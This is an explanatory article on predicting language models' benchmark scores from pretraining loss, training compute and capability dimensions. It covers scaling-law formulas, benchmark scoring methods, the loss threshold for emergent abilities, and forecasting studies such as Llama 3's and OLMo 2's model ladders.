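# Predicting what language models can do from pretraining loss and a few capability dimensions

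## What do pretraining loss and downstream ability mean?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible continuation. Developers first pretrain it, which means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Later they adapt it to answer questions and carry out tasks. People want a model that can answer exam questions or write working programs, and hardly anyone wants one just to continue web pages. Developers who have trained a few small models therefore want to predict how well a large one will do these tasks before paying to train it, because most can afford to do so only once.

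We can make the forecast without running the task itself, either from how well the model predicts text or from its scores on other tests.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

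At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that comes next. A probability of 0.5 on the correct token gives a loss of 0.69 nats, or one bit (nats are the unit for natural logarithms). A probability of 0.1 gives 2.30 nats, and 0.001 gives 6.91. The loss is therefore large when the model is confidently wrong, and zero only when it assigns the correct token a probability of 1.

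The average of this over many positions is the cross-entropy loss. Pretraining loss is that average on the kind of text the model trains on, and validation loss is the average on held-out text, which may come from a different source. A model that spread its probability evenly over those 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10, the same as an even choice among ten tokens. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) interprets perplexity as the average number of random draws from the model's probabilities needed to get the correct word. This is exact for a single word but only approximate over several, because the loss averages the logarithms of the probabilities. If a model gives the correct token a probability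 of 0.5 and then 0.1 at two successive positions, the expected numbers of draws are 2 and 10, which average 6, but the mean loss is 1.50 nats and the perplexity is about 4.5.

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions for the same text. Kaplan and colleagues warned that, because of this dependence, some of their fitted constants had no fundamental meaning. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes, which gives bits per byte.

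### Training compute and the loss formula

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues derived the standard estimate, which depends only on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Running the network forward over one token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

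The estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text the model takes in at once, but this makes little difference in practice. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre obtained 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple rule and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. Mixture-of-experts models can cause a larger error. Each token passes through only some of their parameters, so N must count only those. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, and according to the reference page *MAI-1* its pretraining covered 30 trillion tokens. The rule then gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, while using all trillion parameters would give a figure nearly thirty times too high.

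How does loss depend on N and D? The formula most researchers use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the work behind a DeepMind model named Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. Many words could reasonably follow "she opened the", so even an ideal predictor has to spread its probability over them. A/N^α is the gap between that ideal predictor and the best predictor that a network with N parameters can express. B/D^β is the further gap between that best network and the one that training produces after a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

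The five constants come from fitting. Developers train many small models, record N, D and the final loss of each, and search for the constants that bring the formula closest to the records. This is less routine than it sounds. In the original work the fitting program stopped too early, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot and fitted them again. They obtained

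L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.82, 0.36 and 0.36, and the loss is 2.53. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they are 1.82, 0.08 and 0.08, and the loss is 1.97. Compute is 4,900 times greater and the loss is 0.56 nats lower, which closes most of the gap between the smaller model's loss and the floor of 1.82. The formula also shows why developers scale parameters and data together, since a model with 1 billion parameters can't get below a loss of 2.17 however much text it is trained on.

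All this assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the models used to fit it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call the formula arguably the most popular choice for such work, but show that quite different constants can fit the small models almost equally well and then give different predictions at large scale. A single fitted curve can therefore make a prediction look more certain than it is.

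### How benchmarks are scored

Downstream performance is a model's score on a task other than next-token prediction. The task is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method. The choice of method affects the score more than one might expect.

Models often answer multiple-choice questions without writing anything. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The tester appends each answer option to the question, adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, and counts the option with the highest total as the model's choice. This favors short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. If a wrong answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, and the right answer has five with 0.4 each, the totals are −3.22 and −4.58, so the tester counts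 the wrong answer as the model's choice. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.61 and −0.92, so the right answer scores higher. Testers also divide by length in bytes, or subtract the log-probability the option would have without the question.

Another variant prints the options with letters in front of them and compares only the probabilities of the letters. The format can change a model's apparent ability a lot. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 50% for Mistral-7B when they compared the answer texts and 72% when they used the lettered format. The older GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38% to 27%, which is close to guessing. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the procedure, so a forecast has to hold the procedure fixed.

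For arithmetic problems or factual questions with a short answer, the model generates text and the grader checks whether the answer exactly matches the reference. A script usually has to extract the answer from the surrounding text first, and a correct answer in an unexpected format can be marked wrong. Programming benchmarks such as HumanEval run the generated code against tests instead of comparing its text with a reference. Because a second attempt may succeed after the first fails, testers often report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves.

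Comparing options requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not release, whereas generated answers are available from any model that one can query.

### Chance level and the logistic curve

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), for example, which scores models on four-option trivia in several languages, takes 0.25 as its random baseline. On exact-match and coding tasks the chance level is close to zero. To put benchmarks on a common footing, researchers rescale the accuracy Q:

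Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

Guessing now scores 0, a perfect result scores 1, and 40% accuracy on a four-option test becomes 0.2. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) estimated the chance level for its multiple-choice tasks from the average score of ten very small models, rather than assuming it.

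Scores near chance are also noisy. On a test of 100 four-option questions, guessing has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so the developer learns almost nothing from a score of 28%.

Scores have a floor and a ceiling, but the quantities that might predict them, such as the logarithm of compute, do not, so a straight line through the scores would eventually pass 100%. The common fix is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here x is a weighted sum of the predictors plus a constant, and the weights come from fitting. For a test with chance level c, the predicted accuracy is c + (1 − c)σ(x).

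| x | σ(x) | Accuracy on a four-option test |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 26% |
| −2 | 0.12 | 34% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 99% |

Equal steps in x produce small gains at the ends of the curve and large ones in the middle. If a developer's small models all sit in the top rows of the table, it is hard to predict where the climb begins, because the curve is nearly flat there. The upper end of the curve can also mislead, because even a perfect model will score below 100% on a benchmark that contains mislabelled questions.

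Researchers can also use the curve in reverse. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models, uses it this way to guess a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores.

### Base models and post-trained models

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. MAI-Thinking-1 is the post-trained version of a base model named MAI-Base-1.

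Pretraining loss describes the base model, while the public mostly uses post-trained models. Testers can still run benchmarks on base models by putting a few solved examples in the prompt or by comparing the probabilities of answer options, and much of the research on forecasting does this. This separates the effect of pretraining from whatever the developer did afterwards, but it means studying models that few people use.

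### Two predictors and what each one claims

Loss is measured on text. Finding it requires access to the model's probabilities or the developer's training records, but no benchmark. The claim is that pretraining loss determines downstream performance, so two models with the same loss should score about the same on a given task, however they reached that loss. Under the refitted formula above, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.30 after about 340 billion tokens, and one with 7 billion parameters reaches it after about 31 billion. If the claim holds, a tester should not be able to tell the two apart by their scores, although one is seven times larger and the other was trained on eleven times more text. A consistent gap between such pairs would be evidence against the claim, as would a task on which scores stay flat or get worse while the loss keeps falling.

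Strictly, the claim applies only to models that share their training data and tokenizer, because otherwise "the same loss" has no clear meaning. Whether it also holds for other models is an empirical question.

Capability dimensions are a few numbers that summarize a model's scores across many benchmarks. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, these numbers may be enough to reconstruct all of a model's scores approximately. Researchers usually extract them by applying principal component analysis to a table of scores for many models. This requires only the scores, so it also works for closed models whose developers publish neither loss nor compute.

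Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) make the boldest version of this claim in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They propose that a model's performance on complex tasks is a function of a few such dimensions, which all models share, and that model families (models of different sizes built to one recipe) differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability on those dimensions. It would count against this if the number of dimensions needed grew with every added benchmark, if dimensions that described the old benchmarks well failed on a new one, or if two families with the same values on every dimension kept scoring differently on some task. Summarizing existing scores with a few dimensions is easy, so the claim is useful only if it predicts scores that played no role in the fit.

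If loss alone determined every benchmark score, models trained on the same data would differ along a single dimension, from worse to better, and one number would be enough to place each of them. Principal component analysis might still need more than one component to capture this, because it fits straight lines and benchmark scores follow curves. But scores could also move together along one dimension for reasons that have little to do with loss. And if models with equal loss on the same text differ in some second, stable way, such as one being better at code and the other at general knowledge, then loss misses a difference that the benchmarks measure.

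## Do models with the same pretraining loss perform alike?

It is not obvious that two models with the same pretraining loss should do equally well on a test, although loss and test answers are closely connected. By the definition of loss, the probability that a model gives the correct answer y to a prompt x is

p(y | x) = exp(−ℓ(y | x))

where ℓ(y | x) is the model's total loss on the tokens of that answer. With a loss of 3 nats the model gives the answer 5% of the time, and with a loss of 1 it does so 37% of the time. But ℓ covers a few particular tokens, while pretraining loss is an average over all the tokens in all the documents. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ran the main experiment in support of the claim, and they point out this difference themselves.

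Suppose that math makes up 1% of the training text, and that a model's loss on it falls from 3 to 1 nats per token while nothing else changes. The model is far better at math, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. By the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens would get the same 0.02 reduction from training on about 17% more text of the usual kind. Someone who saw only the average couldn't tell these two cases apart. If the loss on the other 99% of the text rose by just over 0.02, the average would not change despite the improvement in math.

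If the training text contains nothing like the question, the loss on its answer depends on how well the model generalizes. Du and colleagues note that generalization may depend on things other than pretraining loss, such as model size. In image recognition, very large networks often do better on new images than smaller ones, even when both fit their training images.

### Early evidence from the OPT models

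*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied six models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six share a tokenizer and a training corpus. The researchers tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from the large BIG-Bench collection, with two solved examples in each prompt.

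The curves of average accuracy against validation perplexity largely overlapped for models of different sizes. They separated when accuracy was plotted against training compute or the number of training tokens. At equal compute, smaller models did better than larger ones, except for the very smallest, and at equal numbers of tokens, larger models did better.

Their results suggest why average loss might still indicate what a model has learned. They tracked predictions for individual tokens during training and found that models of different sizes make similar predictions at similar perplexity. Small models stop improving early on prepositions, determiners and punctuation, and larger models stop improving on the same tokens before going on to others. If all models in a family learn the same things in the same order, the average loss shows how far a model has progressed, and so indirectly what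 it has learned about any particular subject.

Two models with the same average loss can still differ on unusual text. Xia and colleagues generated texts by subtracting the probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter model from those of their smallest model, to get text that is likely under the small model but not the large one. The results were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Perplexity on these texts rises with model size and follows validation perplexity less closely than it does on other texts.

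They also found that the average does not show how accuracy improves. As models grow, they assign more probability to both the correct and the incorrect options in multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy rises only when these probabilities begin to diverge, so a lower loss on correct answers does not by itself raise accuracy.

### An experiment with 31 models

Du and colleagues trained their own models so they could choose the sizes and the amounts of text. They used the same corpus, tokenizer and architecture for every model. The corpus had four parts English to one part Chinese, the vocabulary had 65,000 tokens, and the architecture was close to that of Meta's LLaMA models. They trained three large models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, the first two on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets, which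 covered six kinds of task in both languages.

On each dataset, the points from the three models fell on one curve. At a loss of about 2.00, for example, models of different sizes had indistinguishable scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The table gives the Pearson correlation between loss and score, which would be −1 if the points lay exactly on a falling straight line.

| Task | English dataset | Correlation | Chinese dataset | Correlation |
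|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.982 |
| Likely continuation of a situation | HellaSwag | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.963 | C3 | −0.993 |
| What a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.972 |
| School and professional exams | MMLU | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.884 |
| Math word problems | GSM8K | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.829 |

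The correlations in the last two rows are weaker partly because the curves stay flat and then climb. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the checkpoints, is −0.975 for GSM8K, so lower loss almost always went with a higher score. For MMLU it is only −0.804, presumably because many checkpoints scored at chance level and their order was random. All these figures pool the three models, so they do not measure how much two models' scores differ at the same loss. The evidence that models with the same loss score alike is that their points overlap in the plots.

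Developers shrink the training updates on a schedule, and a model does best when the schedule ends with its training, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run is not quite equivalent to a finished model. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models from scratch, each with its own schedule. The models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. They also fell largely on shared curves. But they all scored close to chance on the exams and the math problems, so the evidence for the harder tasks comes only from the three large runs.

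They then plotted the scores of the three large models against training compute instead of loss. On most tasks the models lay on separate curves, so loss was a better predictor than compute. The agreement between sizes was therefore not just a result of all models improving with more training.

### The threshold at a loss of 2.2

On MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. This threshold was about the same for all three models and all four datasets, although the datasets differ in language, subject and answer format. RACE has much the same format as MMLU, but its scores rose without this delay. Du and colleagues suspect this is because RACE is easier, since each question comes with the article that contains the answer.

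Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, and some researchers think this kind of scoring makes abilities seem to appear suddenly. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One of them, the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, also began to improve only once loss fell below the threshold.

The other was the Brier score, which did improve earlier. It is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. They warn that a falling Brier score need not mean that a model has learned anything about the questions. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each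 option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, half as much, though neither model uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows any knowledge, and the models did not score below 0.75 until their loss had passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues use this to redefine emergent abilities, which researchers had previously defined as abilities that large models have and small ones lack. In their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If we rescale scores so that chance is 0, the score is 0 as long as the loss is at or above a threshold η, and below η it rises as the loss falls. The older definition then follows from a scaling law. With a fixed number of training tokens, the data term in the loss formula is constant, which leaves

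L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss of an infinitely large model and N₀ is a constant. Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Among models trained on the same amount of text, the ability seems to depend on size. A smaller model can also gain it by training on more text, if its loss can fall below η.

### Why the threshold does not carry over to other models

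Du and colleagues checked whether the result held for two model families from other developers. For LLaMA, with sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, they read losses and scores on six tasks off the plots in the original paper. Most points fell on one curve, but the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss while its loss was above 1.8. This affected only the first 10% of its training tokens. Du and colleagues suggest that the LLaMA team may have smoothed its curves, which would distort the early points most, but they could not check this without the checkpoints.

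Because the Pythia checkpoints are public, the researchers could compute the losses themselves. On each of the six tasks, Pythia models of different sizes followed the same curve of performance against loss. But the researchers could not test the threshold with either Pythia or LLaMA, because the largest Pythia model does not beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and the LLaMA team published no training curves for those two benchmarks.

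The exact claim is that models with the same pretraining loss perform alike if they share a corpus, a tokenizer and an architecture. Results within the LLaMA family and within the Pythia family support this, but they do not show that a LLaMA model and a Pythia model with the same loss would perform alike.

The value 2.2 therefore applies to only one set of models. Suppose their tokens average 4 bytes and another developer's average 5. Two models that predict a text equally well per byte would then have losses of 2.2 and 2.75. The corpus also matters, since a developer who adds text that is easy to predict, such as repetitive code, lowers the average loss without teaching the model anything about law or history. Xia and colleagues found that some BIG-Bench tasks improved sharply once validation perplexity fell below 8, which is a loss of 2.08. Its closeness to 2.2 means little, because the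 tokenizer, corpus and tasks were different.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test whether changing one part of the training recipe at a time changed the relation between losses. Model size, the length of text a model takes in at once, and the settings of the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) had almost no effect. Architecture also made little difference, even though they compared Llama, a transformer like nearly all well-known language models, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Only changing the training data changed the relation substantially.

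They measured performance by the loss on correct answers, not by accuracy. This works even for models that are still guessing, as many of theirs were, but it leaves out how correct answers compare with wrong ones, which determines multiple-choice accuracy. Their matched pairs also agree more closely on average than on individual tests. Two models with about 420 million parameters, one Llama and one Mamba, trained on the same mixed text, both had a loss of 2.75 on that text and had average losses on test answers of 4.68 and 4.70. Another such pair, trained on educational web pages, had equal losses of 2.90, but their answer losses on an easy science test were 5.73 for Llama and 5.27 for Mamba.

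Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested whether models with the same loss perform alike even when some were trained on repeated or paraphrased text, a question that matters more as developers run short of new text. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh text alone, on text repeated for up to 64 passes, or on fresh text plus paraphrases written by another model. They measured validation loss, the loss on held-out documents, because a model can lower its loss on repeated text by memorizing it. Average accuracy on five language tasks followed one curve against validation loss, whichever way a model had reached it. For tasks that were too hard for such small models, including GSM8K and programming, they measured the loss on the reference answers and again found one curve. They conclude that validation loss is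 a sufficient statistic for capability, meaning that nothing else about the training adds information. Averages over several tasks don't justify such a strong conclusion, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

### From correlation to cause

As training compute rises within one recipe, the average loss falls, and so do the losses on math, code and Chinese. GSM8K scores would therefore form a smooth curve against the average loss even if they depended only on the loss on math. In the experiment of Du and colleagues, Chinese was only a fifth of the text, yet the average loss over both languages predicted the Chinese scores about as well as the English ones. They take this as a sign that models learn the two languages in very similar ways. It also means that their data cannot show whether Chinese scores depend on the average loss or on the loss on Chinese.

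Their experiment rules out size and compute as what determines the score, because models with the same loss performed alike even when they differed in size and amount of training text. But it can't separate the effect of the average loss from the effects of everything else that changes with it. Separating them requires changing the training so that ability changes while the average loss stays the same.

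Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Nexus* by changing only the optimizer. Each batch of text gives a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest. Optimizers normally add up the gradients of several batches before updating the model. Nexus instead takes a small step on a temporary copy of the model for each batch in turn, then applies the copy's total change to the model itself. This favors parameter values at which different sources of text have similar gradients.

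They give a mathematical reason why this should matter. Each source of text has its own best parameter values. If the losses are quadratic and a new task resembles the training sources, the expected loss on the new task is

C + aσ²/K

where C is the training loss, a is the curvature, K is the number of sources and σ² measures how far apart their best values lie. Two models with the same C can then differ on a new task if their σ² differs. The losses of real networks are not quadratic, so this explains the idea more than it proves anything about them.

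The experiment is more convincing. Chen and colleagues trained two models with about 3 billion parameters on the same data with the same settings, one with the standard optimizer and one with Nexus. The standard model reached a pretraining loss of 1.606 and the Nexus model reached 1.602. On GSM8K the standard model scored 44% and the Nexus model 59%, and on a harder math benchmark they scored 32% and 40%. The Nexus model's average over eight benchmarks was 3.2 percentage points higher. The 0.004 difference in loss seems too small to explain this. Another optimizer, Muon, lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised the average by 2.3 points, and at that rate a reduction of 0.004 would raise the average by only about 0.3 points. When Chen and colleagues varied the strength of Nexus, the version with the lowest loss also did not have the best scores.

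Most of the gain, however, came from the two math benchmarks, and the Nexus model did worse on a set of graduate-level science questions. For a pair of models with 1 billion parameters and identical losses of 1.826, the gain on GSM8K was only 2 points. In the larger pair, the loss on GSM8K answers fell from 1.259 to 1.227. This fits the formula at the start, in which a score depends on the loss on the answers and the average loss over all text is only a proxy for it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had tried only common optimizer settings, and acknowledged that a new kind of optimizer might behave differently.

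Models with the same pretraining loss can also perform differently because of their architecture. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many small networks (the experts) process each token. They trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts lowered training and validation loss, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the loss fell. On GSM8K, however, as more experts lowered the training loss, the loss on correct answers first fell and then rose, and accuracy sometimes dropped. Among models with equal training loss, those that used more experts per token, and therefore more computation, did better at math.

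Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to the different needs of the tasks. Recalling facts benefits from more parameters, while reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter. Extra experts can therefore lower the average loss by storing more facts, without improving arithmetic. Du and colleagues had excluded such architectures from their claim, so this finding is consistent with it and shows that the exclusion matters. Nakamura and colleagues also cite a report by the GLM-4.5 team at Zhipu AI, where Du and Zeng worked, that reasoning performance differed at identical training loss.

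The clearest exceptions are in math. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested models on common sense and exam knowledge but not on multi-step math, which is also missing from Qin and colleagues' accuracy tasks. This choice of tasks may explain some of the apparent disagreement between these studies and the counterexamples.

The problem can also arise in ordinary training. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in two stages. Scores rose as loss fell in the first stage, but lower final losses went with worse scores in the second. The developers suspect that the second-stage text no longer matched the tasks. Only about 10% of it was code, and they note that fitting the whole mixture better can improve the overall average while weakening performance on code.

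*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) proposes replacing the average loss, which counts all tokens equally, with a weighted sum in which each token in a validation text has its own weight. A logistic curve then converts this sum into a predicted task score. Tokens that matter for arithmetic could count heavily in a forecast for GSM8K and hardly at all in one for trivia.

Many researchers still use the plain average because measuring it takes little compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the link between loss and performance "perplexity-capability correspondence" and assume that it holds when the training data stay the same. This lets them compare model designs by loss alone, on models with at most 268 million parameters. They used this method to decide where in a transformer to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network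 in a stable range, and found that putting them before each block works better as models grow. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares similar designs in much deeper models. In one comparison, the model with normalization before each block had a slightly lower training loss than a design called Keel, but Keel did better on the downstream tasks.

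## How are benchmark scores forecast from loss or compute?

If models trained on the same text get similar scores whenever they have the same loss, a developer can predict a large model's score with a two-stage forecast. The developer uses small models to fit one curve for how loss falls as training compute grows and another for how scores rise as loss falls. The first curve predicts the large model's loss from its compute, and the second converts that loss into a score. A direct forecast leaves out the loss and fits scores against compute.

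### The two steps

The first step is to fit an ordinary scaling law for loss. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula gives a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and 1.97 for one of Chinchilla's size. Only finished runs belong on this curve, because a mid-run checkpoint usually has a higher loss than a finished run with the same model size and token count.

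The second step needs pairs of loss and score. These are much cheaper to collect, since every checkpoint supplies one. Suppose that the pairs for a four-option test lie on the logistic curve

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(5(L − 2.2)))

which has its midpoint at a loss of 2.2 and a steepness of 5 per nat. The small model then scores 37% and the large one 82%. None of the developer's small models has come anywhere near 82%, so the forecast depends on both curves keeping their shape well beyond the data.

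In 2023, OpenAI made an early public forecast of a benchmark score for GPT-4 directly from compute, without using loss. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, OpenAI fitted a power law to the mean logarithm of smaller models' pass rates on the programming benchmark HumanEval, then extrapolated from runs with a thousandth of the compute. On a logarithmic scale, going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, so the rare successes of small models still provide information. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems did not always improve with scale, even though the average did.

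### Forecasts from the loss on general text

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error rate over many tasks. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. Many were trained on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute. Developers often overtrain small models this way because a small model is cheaper to run after training.

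For the first step they rewrote the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues in terms of compute C and the number of training tokens per parameter, M. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, we have N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). If the two exponents α and β are equal, and η is half their value, substitution gives

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) · C^(−η)

where a and b are new constants. M changes the height of the curve but not the exponent, so a law fitted mostly to models with 20 tokens per parameter can also apply to models with hundreds.

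The second step uses

Err(L) = ε − k · e^(−γL)

where Err is the average error rate and ε, k and γ come from fitting. A simple case shows where this form comes from. A model with loss L gives the correct token a typical probability of e^(−L). If it has to get ℓ tokens right in a row, it succeeds with a probability of about e^(−ℓL), and its error rate is 1 − e^(−ℓL). For a three-token answer, a loss of 1 means success 5% of the time, and a loss of 0.2 means success 55% of the time. Gadre and colleagues replace the two ones and the ℓ with free constants, because an average over varied tasks has no single answer length.

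Researchers fitted the loss law to five small models and added a sixth, with 1.4 billion parameters, to fit the error law. They then predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as all six together. The forecast was off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true error rate for the three training sets. For a heavily overtrained model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 900 billion tokens, it was off by 3.6%.

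The 0.05% error must be partly luck, because the same forecast was off by 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the sixth model out of the second fit. They also averaged only the 17 tasks, out of a collection of 46, on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored at least 10 points above chance. A later reanalysis found that many of the 46 do not scale smoothly. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%. If the true error rate were 30%, an 82% miss would be about 25 percentage points.

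Averaging forecasts across tasks reduces the error because some forecasts are too high and others too low. If the forecasts for 17 tasks each had an independent error of about 10 points, their average would typically be off by about 10/√17, or 2.4 points. A developer who cares about one task would still face an error of about 10 points.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, forecast scores on individual tasks. They trained 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Their method, FLP, fits a power law from compute to loss on a validation set of web text, code, math and scientific papers, then a straight line from that loss to the task score. A straight line can't fit the whole range of scores, but they discarded every checkpoint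 that scored less than 5 points above chance, which removes the flat part at the bottom. They also tried logistic curves, which predicted less well.

On six benchmarks, including HumanEval and TriviaQA, FLP's relative error was at most 5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and at most 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model may have been harder to predict because it was trained on fewer tokens per parameter, not because of its size. Chen and colleagues trained it on the same amount of text as the 7-billion model, so it had about 97 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion model and the small models had about 180. A scaling law based only on compute cannot account for that difference.

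They also found that average loss stopped predicting scores when they varied the share of code in the training text, because opposite changes in the losses on code and on other text can cancel out. A second version of the method therefore predicts the loss on each kind of text separately and uses a small neural network to convert these losses into a score. It predicted the scores of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to within 10% on most benchmarks.

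### Forecasts from the loss on correct answers

Forecasts can also be adapted to a task by measuring loss on the task's correct answers instead of on general text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this before training Llama 3.1 405B. Using small models trained with up to 10^22 operations, Meta fitted a straight line from compute to the normalized loss on the correct answers to ARC-Challenge. It then fitted a logistic curve from this loss to accuracy. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times the compute of the largest small models, and the forecast was slightly below its actual score.

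That is a very long extrapolation, but for the second step Meta also used points from the older Llama 2 models. These models were much better at the task than the small models, so they helped fit the upper part of the logistic curve. Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and different training data, so this approach assumed that answer loss and accuracy were related in a similar way in both families. One success on one benchmark also gives little idea of how large the error usually is.

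*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The ladder consists of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of text. It was used to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train those two.

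For each benchmark, they measured the loss on the correct answers in bits per byte and fitted the formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β to it, as if it were a pretraining loss. They then fitted a logistic curve with four free constants to about 1,400 checkpoints to predict accuracy from this loss. Early checkpoints are noisy, so they dropped the first tenth of every run and averaged neighboring checkpoints. They also added an artificial point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%, to constrain the curve when the small models had learned too little to show where it should level off.

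The forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, they were within 2 points. Bhagia and colleagues computed all these scores by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer texts. They did not rely on the format with lettered options because models score at chance on it until they have several billion parameters, so the scores of small models show no trend to fit.

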